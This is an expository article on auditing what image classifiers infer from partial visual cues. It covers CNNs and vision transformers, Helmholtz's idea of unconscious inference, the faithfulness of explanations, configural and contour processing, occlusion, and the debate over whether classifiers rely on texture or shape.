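# Auditing the inferences vision models make from partial visual cues

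## Cues, categories and what an audit asks

An image classifier is a trained model that maps an image to scores for a set of categories. Much of the research on classifiers uses ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Classifiers often name an object correctly when most of it is out of view. A patch of fur, an outline, or a background in which the object usually appears may be enough. This is useful because objects in ordinary photographs overlap and run off the edge of the frame, but it also causes errors, because the same cue can appear without the object.

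### From pixels to a category

The classifier receives a colour photograph of a living room, 224 pixels on each side, as 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, the red, green and blue intensities of every pixel. These numbers pass through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the products and usually applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. The resulting values for a given image are the activations. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many labelled photographs so that the correct category scores higher, and the weights stay fixed afterwards.

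The sequence ends with a list of activations, $h$. For each category $k$, the model has a list of weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$, which it uses to compute a raw score called a logit, $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities: $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. With only three categories and logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 2 for "rabbit", the probabilities are about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. If an edit to the photograph lowers the "dog" logit from 3 to 1 and leaves the others unchanged, the probability of "cat" rises to 94 per cent, although its logit is still 5. An auditor who looks only at probabilities can therefore mistake evidence against "dog" for evidence in favour of "cat".

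A network can use two distant parts of an image jointly only after it has combined information about them. A convolutional network (CNN) does this gradually. Its layers consist of filters, small grids of weights, commonly three by three, that slide across the image and compute one weighted sum at each position. Each filter keeps the same weights throughout, so it responds to the same pattern anywhere in the image. The next layer slides its own filters over the resulting maps. With three-by-three filters, an activation depends on a window three pixels wide after one layer and five pixels wide after two. Most networks also shrink the maps along the way, which widens the window faster. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, measured how strongly activations at the centre of a map respond to each input pixel. In ResNets,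 a widely used family of CNNs, activations in early layers responded mainly to nearby pixels, and this region grew gradually in later layers.

A vision transformer can combine information from distant parts of an image in its first layer. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, took the transformer, an architecture built for text, and gave it pieces of images in place of words. The model cuts the photograph into square patches. If the living room photograph is 224 by 224 pixels and each patch is 16 by 16, there are 196 patches. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the model adds a second learned vector for the patch's position. It also adds one extra vector, the class token, to the sequence. Each self-attention layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a weight for every pair of vectors, and the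 layer uses these weights to update each vector with a weighted average of information from all the vectors. After the last layer, the classification head computes the logits from the class token.

Raghu and colleagues tested whether transformers use this freedom by averaging, over 5,000 images, the distance across which each head draws information. The lowest layers had a mix of short-range and long-range heads, while the highest layers had only long-range ones. Large transformers trained on ImageNet alone, without first training on a much bigger collection, did not develop the short-range heads and also classified worse. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) visualised the features of both architectures and found that they still share a progression from abstract patterns in early layers to concrete objects in late ones, and that both detect backgrounds.

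### A cat behind a sofa

Suppose a sofa hides most of a cat in a photo of a living room. The cat's ears and some whiskers show above the backrest, and a food bowl stands on the floor on the other side of the photo. The classifier gives its highest logit to "cat".

A cue is a property or part of an image that can change a model's support for a category. The ears, the whiskers and the bowl could all be cues, as could things that are harder to name, such as the texture of the fur at the base of an ear. Each of these is a partial cue, meaning that it leaves out most of what identifies the animal, including its body, tail and gait. A feature is a pattern in the network's activations, in one unit or along a direction, that responds to some property of the image. A unit that becomes active for pointed, furry triangles would be a feature, and the ears in the photograph would be the cue that activates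 it. Cues and features need not match one to one, since a single feature may respond to bowls, hubcaps and plates.

An implicit premise is an unstated regularity that the model relies on. If the ears raise the cat logit, the premise is roughly that things with such ears are cats. If the bowl raises it, the premise is that a bowl on the floor indicates a cat. Both may hold for nearly every photograph in the training set, but for different reasons. Cats have such ears because of their anatomy, while they appear near bowls because people feed them and take pictures indoors. The bowl premise fails in a pet shop or a dog owner's home. A shortcut is a premise that holds in the training data but fails where the model is meant to work.

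### Perception as unconscious inference

Going from two ears to "cat" looks like an inference in the sense that the conclusion goes beyond the evidence and could be false while the evidence stays the same. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the idea that seeing works like this to Ibn al-Haytham, more than 800 years before the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz (1821–1894), who usually gets the credit.

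Helmholtz held that nerves deliver only the effects objects have on them, and that sensations are signs of their causes and need not resemble them. In the passages of his *Physiological Optics* translated by Patton in *Helmholtz's Physiological Psychology*, he called the operations that lead from sign to object unconscious. He compared them to an inference because they take us from an effect on the senses to the idea of its cause. In his 1878 lecture *The Facts of Perception*, he gave this inference a logical form. The major premise is a rule formed from a long series of experiences that have since faded from memory, and the rule need never have been put into words. A fresh sense impression supplies the minor premise.

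Patton illustrates this with shadows. Long oblong shadows on a pavement at dusk usually come from tall buildings (the major premise), and a walker comes across such a shadow (the minor premise). The walker therefore sees it as the shadow of a building, and may even see a bump on it as a window. But suppose the walker is in a strange city, with a row of ships in harbour across the street, and the "building" is a ship and the "window" a sail. The error comes from applying a rule learned on other streets, not from the walker's eyesight.

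Helmholtz compared perception to a native language, which an adult understands without knowing when or from which examples he learned it. Similarly, training a classifier produces weights but no list of the photographs that shaped them, so nobody can look up why a bowl counts as evidence for a cat.

The physiologist Ewald Hering held that the ability to see things in spatial order is inborn, whereas Helmholtz thought that people learn it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann von Helmholtz*. Image classifiers differ in a similar way. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that a CNN has locality built into every layer, while a vision transformer begins training with position vectors that carry no information about which patches are neighbours, and has to learn all spatial relations between them. The transformer therefore may not learn that nearby pixels belong together,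 which a CNN's designers build in as an assumption.

### Does a network hold premises?

A sceptic will say that a classifier infers nothing and only computes a function from 150,528 numbers to 1,000. Its weights contain no sentence about bowls and cats, and nothing in the network treats one number as a reason for another. "Food bowls indicate cats" is an interpretation that a person adds afterwards, and other interpretations would fit the same function. Psychologists made a related objection to Helmholtz's idea of unconscious inference, which they called a contradiction in terms because they took inference to be conscious. The American psychologist James Gibson went further and denied that even human perception needs inference, arguing that the information in a scene is rich enough to specify what is there.

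The Open Encyclopedia responds to Gibson that visual input rarely permits only one interpretation, so some process must select one. It then describes unconscious inferences as just the stages of a neural network's processing that resolve ambiguous input. This description seems too broad. By that standard, a coin-sorting machine infers a coin's denomination from its diameter, and a sceptic could accept this while still questioning what the word "inference" adds.

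A better reply is that an auditor can ascribe a premise to a model when interventions show that its output depends on the regularity in question. This makes no claim about sentences inside the network. The auditor can remove the bowl from the photograph, leave the ears, and check whether the cat logit falls. They can also paste the bowl into pictures of empty rooms to check whether the logit rises, and paste in a flowerpot of the same size to check whether it has the same effect. These tests need many photographs, because a premise is general. If the bowl has its effect across them and the flowerpot does not, the model's output depends on the regularity that bowls go with cats, whatever form this takes in the weights.

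Helmholtz offers some support for this. He regarded each movement of the eyes or hands as an experiment that tests whether the observer has understood the stable relations among things, and he thought such experiments far more convincing than passive watching. An ordinary classifier cannot run them because it receives one still image and cannot change its viewpoint, so the auditor has to intervene instead.

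Unlike a function, a premise can be true or false. "Food bowls indicate cats" may be true of the training photographs and false of a boarding kennel, which someone planning to use the classifier in a kennel needs to know. But the sceptic is right that the interventions never single out one wording, so an ascribed premise is only as specific as the alternatives the auditor has ruled out. The results above also fit "shiny round things on floors indicate cats", and the auditor would have to test something like a hubcap to rule that out.

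### What an audit asks

For the sofa photograph, an auditor asks which cues influenced the model's decision, through which intermediate features, and whether anyone can check the answer.

Cues are parts of the image that affect the output, and a set of cues is sufficient if it would keep the decision on its own. Features are inside the network, and they can differ between two models that respond to the same cues. In one model, the bowl might activate a feature for bowls that feeds the cat logit directly. In another, the bowl, tiles and skirting board might together activate a feature for kitchens, which might then raise the cat logit. Removing the bowl could lower the logit by the same amount in both models, yet a repair that works on the first might not work on the second. Some researchers also try to isolate a circuit, a small part of the network that they claim carries out the whole step.

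Whether an audit's finding can be tested depends on how the auditor words it. If the finding is that "the bowl adds two points to the cat logit", anyone can remove the bowl and check whether the logit falls by two points. A finding that "the model recognised a home with pets" can't be tested until the auditor specifies which image would count against it.

Checking matters because explanations can persuade without being right. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the model's prediction. They wrote about language-processing systems, but the distinction applies equally to images. To show that a useful explanation can be unfaithful, they invented an example of a system that explains a text model with a heat map, which scores each word by its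 supposed influence. The map highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the maps of content words more convincing, so they trust the model more when it is right and do better at their task. The maps are useful, and even plausible when the model is right, but they have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

The cat photograph gives a less contrived example. A heat map that highlights the ears would satisfy almost any viewer, since a person would go by the ears. If the cat logit actually depended on the bowl, studying the map more closely would not reveal it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement at all, because people cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model, and if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation.

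The usual substitute is erasure, in which the tester deletes the parts that the explanation ranks highest and expects the decision to change, or deletes the lowest-ranked parts and expects it to stay the same. Jacovi and Goldberg trace such tests to the assumption, which they do not endorse, that the parts of an input contribute independently. This assumption can fail in the cat example. If either the ears or the whiskers are enough for "cat", deleting the ears changes nothing, and the test counts against a map that had correctly marked them.

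No settled measure has replaced these tests. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), on language models' explanations of themselves, reports no agreed metric for faithfulness, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) says the field still relies on proxies, each with its own assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to ever be strictly faithful, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They would instead grade how faithful a method is for particular models and tasks, or for regions of the input space. Auditors might then trust a heat-map method on photographs of whole cats in daylight but not on photographs of cats partly hidden behind sofas.

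## Adding up local evidence and reading the arrangement of parts

When ears, whiskers and a food bowl appear in one photograph, the classifier has to combine them into a single logit for "cat". Each cue might add a fixed amount wherever it appears, or the amount might depend on the arrangement, so that two ears count for more above a pair of eyes than elsewhere in the image. Networks do some of both, in proportions that vary with the model and the category.

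### Evidence that adds up

The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds. If a model gives "cat" the probability $p$, the log-odds are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Zero means even chances, and a positive value means "cat" is more likely than not. With a softmax over only two categories, "cat" and "no cat", the log-odds equal the "cat" logit minus the "no cat" logit.

Suppose the model starts at −4, a probability of about 0.02, before any cue counts. In the sofa photograph the ears add 2, the whiskers 1.5, the visible fur 1 and the food bowl 1.5:

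$$-4 + 2 + 1.5 + 1 + 1.5 = 2, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} \approx 0.88$$

Without the bowl, the total is 0.5 and the probability is about 0.62, so the model still slightly favours a cat. Suppose the original photograph is then cut up and rearranged, with the whiskers on the ceiling, the ears on the floor and the bowl on top of the sofa. If every cue survives intact, the probability is still 0.88, because the formula adds the same terms and does not include their positions.

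Such a model would be easy to audit, because removing the bowl always lowers the log-odds by 1.5, whatever else is in the picture. The drop in probability still varies. If the ears are also out of view, removing the bowl lowers the log-odds from 0 to −1.5 and the probability from 0.50 to 0.18, a bigger drop than the one from 0.88 to 0.62 when the ears are visible.

Adding is also statistically sound if the cues occur independently, both among photographs with cats and among those without. Each cue should then contribute the natural logarithm of how many times more often it occurs with a cat than without one. A contribution of 2 for ears would mean that ears occur about 7.4 times as often in photographs with cats. But ears and whiskers tend to appear together because they are on the same head, so a model that added both at full value would count some of the evidence twice. Training can partly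 correct for this by giving each a smaller weight.

### How far a bag of patches gets

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built a network that combines local evidence only by adding it up. They took a ResNet and replaced many of its three-by-three filters with one-by-one filters, which do not enlarge the area of the image that an activation depends on. Each activation in the last layer therefore depends on a square 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version. The network computes class logits for every square and averages them over the image. They named the models BagNets, after older "bag-of-features" classifiers that counted local patterns and ignored their positions.

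A 33-by-33-pixel square covers about 2 per cent of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph. With squares of that size, the model ranked the correct ImageNet category among its top five 87.6 per cent of the time. With 17-pixel squares, it did so 80.5 per cent of the time, which matches AlexNet, a well-known CNN from 2012.

Every logit is computed from known squares, so Brendel and Bethge could look up which squares counted most. Fingers in front of a greenish background were strong evidence for the tench, a large fish that people in the photographs tend to hold up. Text was the main evidence for book jackets, so writing on T-shirts and websites also counted towards that category.

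A bag-of-patches model can do well, but ordinary networks may work differently. Brendel and Bethge tested this by blanking out well-separated squares of an image, first one at a time and then all together. In an additive model, the changes in the logit from blanking each square sum to the change from blanking them all. Five loose wheels would count as more evidence for "bike" in such a model than a photograph of a bicycle would. VGG-16, an older CNN, was nearly additive for parts more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction between distant parts.

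Brendel and Bethge also turned photographs into textures that keep the local patterns but scramble the layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent, while people found the task far harder. The texture method does not work on ResNets, so this result concerns one family of networks. They suggested that deep networks had improved on older bag-of-features models mostly through better fine-tuning rather than a different strategy. Their measurements support this more strongly for VGG-16 than for the deeper models.

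### Scrambling the features

Cutting up an image also damages the parts and leaves sharp edges at the seams. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, avoided this by scrambling activations instead. They trained CNNs whose last-layer activations depend on windows of 11 to 227 pixels, froze the weights, and fed those activations to a second network that could combine them across the whole image. They could shuffle the positions of the activations between the two networks without damaging any part.

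Shuffling at test time reduced accuracy a lot on a collection of line drawings and only slightly on a collection of animal photographs, with ImageNet in between. Some of that drop could have occurred because the shuffled inputs were unlike any the second network saw in training. To address this, Farahat and colleagues trained the second network from scratch on features in a fixed scrambled order. On ImageNet and the animal photographs, adding this network did not improve accuracy over the first network alone, but adding one trained on the correct order did. The arrangement must have carried information that the second network could use.

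The effect also differed between ImageNet categories. Scrambling hardly lowered the scores for rapeseed, brain coral and zebra, which have distinctive surfaces, but it lowered them a great deal for water tower, electric locomotive and horse cart. With 11-pixel windows, categories kept from 5 to 91 per cent of their score. An auditor who finds that a classifier adds up local evidence for zebras therefore can't assume it does so for locomotives.

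These CNNs made only limited use of the arrangement of parts. Even for line drawings, widening the first network's window beyond 47 pixels, which covers between 4 and 5 per cent of the image, helped little. Farahat and colleagues found no evidence that the networks captured the global shape of objects.

### The same pieces, a different animal

Configural processing is recognition that depends on how parts are arranged as well as which parts are present. A direct test would rearrange the same parts so that the right answer changes. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) made 72 pairs of such images. In one pair, the same 16 square pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

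A diffusion model, which generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps, produced the pairs. At each step, the model estimated the noise in the image as it stood and again with the pieces rearranged. The program put the second estimate back into the original order and added it to the first. Repeating this gradually made the same pieces look like one animal in the original arrangement and the other when rearranged.

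The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which a model names both animals correctly. With nine animals to choose from, guessing succeeds on 1 pair in 81. A model that strictly added up evidence from the 16 pieces would score zero, because it would give both pictures in a pair the same logits and therefore the same name.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models. The table gives some of their scores, with the number of pairs each score amounts to.

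| Model | What it learned from | Pairs correct, of 72 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | labelled images | 4 | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | labelled images | 12 | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | labelled images | 17 | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14, a vision transformer | images without labels | 44 | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | images with captions | 56 | 77.8% |

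The BagNet is not completely insensitive to order, because its squares can overlap the seams between pieces, and these seams change with the arrangement. Its four pairs suggest that the seams provide little information. The best models performed nearly as well as people, who saw each picture for three-quarters of a second.

Ordinary classification accuracy does not predict these results well. SigLIP ViT-B/16 and the supervised ViT-B/16 both classify about 75 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, yet SigLIP solved more than three times as many pairs. Training methods that make models rely more on shape than texture barely changed the score.

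But a low score could have more than one cause. The pictures imitate black paint on a grey background, and a model that learned from photographs may be bad at recognising painted animals. If a model recognised each picture half the time, independently, it would get about a quarter of the pairs right, which is roughly the supervised transformer's score. That transformer must also make some use of arrangement, because it gets 17 pairs right and a model that ignores order would get none.

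Doshi and colleagues ran a second analysis that bears on this worry. They compared activations for pictures that share pieces but show different animals with activations for pictures that show the same animal but share no pieces. In ResNet-50, shared pieces made activations more alike than a shared animal did in every layer, including the last. In EVA-CLIP, another model that learned from captioned images, shared pieces dominated in the early layers, but only the animal mattered by the last layers. So local content dominates ResNet-50's activations, whatever other effects the painted style has on the model.

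### Tracing the long-range interactions

In a vision transformer, patches exchange information only through attention, so an experimenter can restrict how far information travels. Doshi and colleagues did this in one block of DINOv2 at a time. In one condition, each patch could attend only to patches within one or two steps, and in the other, only to patches further away. The class token could still attend to every patch in both conditions.

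Limiting attention to near patches in the middle blocks made the score collapse, while limiting it to far patches changed little. The supervised transformer depended less on distant patches. Doshi and colleagues conclude that long-range attention is both necessary and sufficient for the score. However, the two conditions remove very different numbers of patches. DINOv2 divides the image into 256 patches, and at most 13 of them lie within two steps of a given patch, counting the patch itself. Limiting attention to near patches therefore removes at least 243 patches, while limiting it to far patches removes at most 13. Limiting each patch's attention to 13 randomly chosen distant patches would separate the effect of distance from the effect of the number of patches.

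In 2026 the work turned to what these interactions carry. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) splits the activation of patch $p$ for image $x$ into

$$a_p(x) = m + u_p + c_p(x)$$

where $m$ is the average over all images and positions, $u_p$ is how far the average at position $p$ departs from $m$, and $c_p(x)$ is whatever remains. The second term carries position and the third carries content. As a check, simple classifiers could read a patch's coordinates from the full activations but did no better than chance on the content part. The method then splits each attention head's interactions into independent channels and measures whether position or content drives each of them.

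Content drove most of the interaction in both models tested, DINOv2 and a supervised transformer. DINOv2 gave more weight than the supervised model to channels that link content with position. It also kept the image's two-dimensional layout into its intermediate layers, whereas the supervised model had reduced it to nearly one dimension by the middle of the network. This would explain DINOv2's advantage on anagrams, since a model can't use an arrangement that it has lost. But the two models differ in many ways, so the comparison does not show that losing the layout causes the low score.

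*When Models See Wholes*, a conference abstract by Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026), reports that high-scoring models preserve position while attention to distant patches enriches the content at each patch. Its causal evidence is that removing the context from distant patches in the middle blocks collapses the score. An equivalent test for position would disturb only $u_p$ and leave the content unchanged.

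### Objects broken into fragments

Anagrams leave every part in view, but people can also recognise an object from scattered fragments of its outline by linking them into a continuous line, which vision scientists call contour integration. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) reduced pictures of everyday objects such as bananas, boots and sewing machines to fragments along their outlines. They used nine densities, from 12 to 100 per cent of the fragments that would fit. Fifty people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among 12 categories, so chance accuracy was 8.3 per cent.

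The team compared them with 1,038 models. Of these, 621 output ImageNet categories, which allowed a test with no further training. In the other test, every model received a new linear classifier on top of its frozen activations, fitted to 120 fragmented images. The curves that Lonnqvist and colleagues fitted to the results give approximately these accuracies:

| | 12% of fragments | 100% of fragments |
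|---|---|---|
| People | 21% | 83% |
| Models, no further training | 7% | 15% |
| Models, new linear classifier | 25% | 44% |

With 35 per cent of the fragments, people were still right about half the time. Most models without further training performed near chance. The exception was GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that handles both text and images, which came close to human accuracy.

Among models with the new classifier, the number of training images predicted accuracy strongly (r = 0.81). The amount of computation per image predicted it less well (r = 0.33), and the type of architecture mattered little. Only models trained on about 5 billion images began to approach human accuracy. Averaged over all conditions, including intact pictures, the best model reached 55 per cent and the average person 59.

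Lonnqvist and colleagues tested whether people and models integrate contours by using two kinds of fragment. Segments are short lines that follow the direction of the outline, and phosphenes are dots with no direction. They define integration bias as accuracy on segments minus accuracy on phosphenes. People had a clear bias. Models had a smaller one on average, and it tended to be larger in models trained on more data (r = 0.59). Models with a larger bias also did better on the fragment task overall, and the researchers infer that contour integration drives performance.

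There are two reasons for caution here. First, a model near chance on both kinds of fragment has a bias near zero however it works internally, so the link between bias and accuracy is partly built into the measure. Second, segments preserve the local direction of an edge, which dots remove. Small filters tuned to edge direction would therefore get more information from segments, even in a network that never linked one segment to the next. Shifting each segment slightly sideways, so that it keeps its direction but no longer lines up with its neighbours, would help to show whether a model links segments or only uses their individual directions.

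### Objects behind bars

Most of the cat in the sofa photograph is hidden. People handle hidden parts by amodal completion, meaning they perceive the object as continuing behind whatever covers it. A model may instead recognize the object from its visible parts alone, and we can't tell from accuracy alone which of the two it did.

*A deeper look into occlusion types and their impact on object recognition* (King, Aminoff and Leeds, 2026) tested models on pictures of 80 objects, with horizontal bars covering about a quarter of each. Transformers recognized the objects far better than standard CNNs such as ResNet. So did ConvNeXt, a newer CNN that borrows from transformer design but doesn't use attention, so attention is evidently not required.

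Their later paper, *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (2026), adds 165 human participants and compares black bars with bars coloured to match the object or the surrounding scene. People saw a barred picture and then a clear one, each for 150 milliseconds, and judged whether both showed the same kind of object. They were right 93.0 per cent of the time without bars, 87.4 with black bars, 87.1 with object colours and 85.5 with scene colours. Among the three bar types, only the difference between black and scene colours was statistically significant, and it was under two percentage points.

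Most transformers showed a similar trend. The older CNNs did the opposite and were worst with black bars. King and colleagues suggest that colours from the context, especially the scene, help a CNN more than the bars disrupt the outline. An additive model would behave this way if a grass-coloured strip counted as weak evidence for an animal that lives on grass. The order of the colours can be compared between people and models, but their accuracy can't be compared directly, because people made a yes-or-no judgement and the models chose among 1,000 categories.

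### Joining up the outline

Before a network can use the outline of a partly hidden object, it has to represent which patches belong together. Psychologists call this object binding. In the early twentieth century, Gestalt psychologists described several principles that govern it in people. One of these, continuity, is that elements that form a smooth curve tend to look like parts of one object.

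In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) looked for continuity in seven vision transformers. Their images contained two identical blobs a few pixels apart. They trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations of two patches and predicts whether both belong to the same blob. They then applied it to images in which they had rotated the patches or shuffled them within the blob, so the outline was no longer continuous.

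The probes were right 90 to 99 per cent of the time on intact blobs, depending on the model. Accuracy fell by 6 to 12 points on broken blobs and by 9 to 17 points on open curves. Continuity helps, but the probes keep most of their accuracy above chance without it, since guessing would give about 50 per cent and no model fell below 75. Nearness and other cues must account for much of that accuracy. The probes' training images included no broken outlines, so some of the drop may be due to unfamiliar images.

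Tartaglini and Lepori then looked for attention heads that respond to continuity. They slid one patch of a blob's edge in and out of alignment and measured how much neighbouring patches attended to it, compared with the same patch rotated. The heads that responded strongly to alignment were mostly in the first four layers, and largely the same heads responded for blobs, curves and ImageNet objects. Replacing the outputs of the five most sensitive heads with their averages often harmed the probe's performance more on intact blobs than on broken ones. They call this result somewhat preliminary. Their comparison with randomly chosen heads favours the continuity heads in at least one layer per model, which is a lenient standard with twelve layers to choose from.

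Two other papers concern the related problem of telling a figure from its background. *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) traces a preference for convex figures to identifiable attention heads in BEiT, a transformer trained to fill in missing patches. The preference arises early in the network. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) finds that probes for figure and ground still work in most models after random textures replace the originals. Shape alone is therefore enough for the distinction, though the paper leaves open whether models make it the way people do.

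### Completion or more training data?

The case that models need only more training data is strongest for fragmented objects, where the number of training images predicted success much better than architecture did. In the anagram results, the effect of data is hard to separate from that of training method, because DINOv2 learned without labels but also from 142 million images, over a hundred times as many as ImageNet contains.

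The amount of training data can't be the only factor, though. Lonnqvist and colleagues trained small ResNets on ImageNet together with fragmented copies of its pictures. These models acquired an integration bias from little more than a million original photographs, but were slightly less accurate on ordinary colour images. The team suspects that models learn contour integration so slowly from internet photographs because photographers prefer clear views, which makes half-hidden objects rarer in those photographs than in daily life. If people also learn spatial vision, as Helmholtz thought, learning the bias from data would not make it less human-like.

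Whether models complete hidden objects is a separate question, and there is little evidence that they do. An anagram hides nothing, and when bars cover an object, a model may be able to name it from the visible parts alone. The closest evidence comes from King and colleagues, who trained a ResNet on images with bars in colours taken from each image, then used heat maps to compare its activity with and without bars. Its two sets of maps overlapped more than those of a ResNet trained with neutral bars, and slightly less of its activity fell on the bars. They interpret this as a sign of improved reasoning about occlusion, but a network that had only learned to ignore bars would produce the same pattern.

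Completion specifically predicts that, in the sofa photograph, the activations at patches showing only upholstery will carry information about the position of the cat's back, and that altering this information will change the cat logit.

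## Whether models rely on texture, shape or colour

The strip of cat visible above the sofa has an outline, a fur texture and a colour. Researchers have two common ways to test which of these cues a model uses. To measure its preference, they make the cues conflict, for instance by giving a cat the skin of an elephant, and see which one the model follows. To measure its reliance on one cue, they remove that cue from an ordinary photograph and see how much the output changes.

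A model can prefer one cue but rely more on another. The best-known claim in this area, that image classifiers identify objects by texture while people use shape, came from a test of preference. A 2025 test of reliance suggested that classifiers rely more on shape, but a modified version of that test in 2026 suggested that they rely more on texture.

### A cat with the skin of an elephant

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made their conflicting images with style transfer, which redraws one picture so that its local patterns match those of another. The shapes came from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, in 16 everyday categories such as cat, bicycle and bottle. The textures came from 48 other pictures. The animal textures were mostly close-ups of skin or fur, while those for manufactured objects showed many copies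 side by side, such as a picture crowded with bottles. The four CNNs in the test had classified all the source pictures correctly.

The team made five images for each of the 16 × 16 combinations of shape and texture, 1,280 in all. In 80 of them both cues came from the same category, which left 1,200 with a real conflict. The score, called shape bias, is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

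where $n_{\text{shape}}$ counts the images on which the answer matched the shape and $n_{\text{texture}}$ those on which it matched the texture. Any other answer drops out of the calculation.

Ten people who saw each image for a fifth of a second had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent. The models' shape bias was lower, at 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16. The models' tendency to favour texture over shape became known as texture bias.

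Geirhos and colleagues traced this preference to the training data. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photographs had a shape bias of 81 per cent. Local patterns were of little use for classifying these images. A BagNet limited to 9-pixel squares had the right category among its top five for 70 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but a version trained and tested on the repainted ones did so for only 10 per cent. Training on ImageNet evidently encourages networks to identify objects by texture, while a network of the same design relies mostly on shape when texture does not predict the category in its training data.

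### What the ratio leaves out

Suppose one model names the shape 10 times and the texture 5 times in the 1,200 images, and another names the shape 600 times and the texture 300 times. Both have a shape bias of 67 per cent, but the first model names neither cue in 1,185 images and the second in only 300. Shape bias can also rise without a model recognising more shapes. If the second model's texture answers fell from 300 to 100, its shape bias would rise to 86 per cent.

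Such misses are common. Geirhos and colleagues noted that both people and networks seemed to find a substantial fraction of the images hard to recognise. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 22 people to name both cues in these images. The participants got 78 per cent of the shapes right but only 42 per cent of the textures.

This makes the human score of 95.9 per cent harder to interpret, because people can't choose a texture they can't identify. Geirhos and colleagues also told a separate group to ignore shape and report the texture, but this group still showed a substantial shape bias. They concluded that people find it extremely hard to ignore shape, though illegible textures could have produced the same result.

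Networks missed both shape and texture even more often. When Kim and colleagues let CNNs answer with any of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, they named the shape in 4 per cent of the images on average and the texture in 21 per cent. The usual scoring considers only the test's own categories, so a model that ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second is counted as answering "cat" if "rabbit" isn't in the test. This scoring raised the averages to 20 and 30 per cent. It can have little effect on shape bias, the proportion of shape answers among all shape and texture answers. ResNet-50's shape bias was 19 per cent with all categories and 22 per cent with the short list.

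### Objections to the images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised three objections to the design of the conflict test. One is that the transferred "texture" also contains colours and pieces of outline. For example, a model that answers "chair" when shown a boat drawn with a chair texture may be responding to the shapes of chair parts.

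They also pointed out that style transfer covers the background as well as the object, which favours texture in any network that adds up local evidence. Suppose a cat's outline adds 3 to the cat logit and its fur adds 2. In an ordinary photograph, removing the outline then lowers the cat logit more than removing the fur does. Now suppose style transfer replaces the fur with elephant skin, which adds 2 to the elephant logit, and the same skin across the background adds another 2. The elephant logit is now 4 and the cat logit is 3, so the test records a preference for texture in a model that relies more on shape.

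In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues cut texture pictures to the outline of an object and left the background white. The CNNs' texture bias was weaker on these pictures, as the objection predicts, although the researchers warned that such pictures separate texture from shape less clearly.

The remaining objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on small silhouette icons of the 16 categories, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues used written names in their own study but did not repeat the conflict test with names, so the size of this effect is unknown.

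### Removing one cue at a time

Instead, they proposed suppressing one cue at a time in ordinary photographs. According to *Rethinking how models "see"*, an article from BIFOLD, the team's research institute in Berlin, the team first set out to compare models trained on everyday photographs with models trained on satellite images, for which the conflict test does not work.

In the study, a bilateral filter suppressed texture by smoothing fine detail while mostly sparing strong edges. Converting the photographs to greyscale suppressed colour. Cutting each photograph into squares and shuffling them disrupted shape. A three-by-three grid, with squares about 75 pixels wide, disrupts the overall outline, or global shape. A six-by-six grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up parts such as ears and wheels, termed local shape in the study. The score is the accuracy on the altered photographs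 divided by the accuracy on the originals.

Twenty people took the test, which used 800 photographs in 16 categories. Each person saw only one version of each photograph, for a fifth of a second, and could also answer "not clear". The table shows the percentage of their accuracy that people and some of the models kept.

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
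|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
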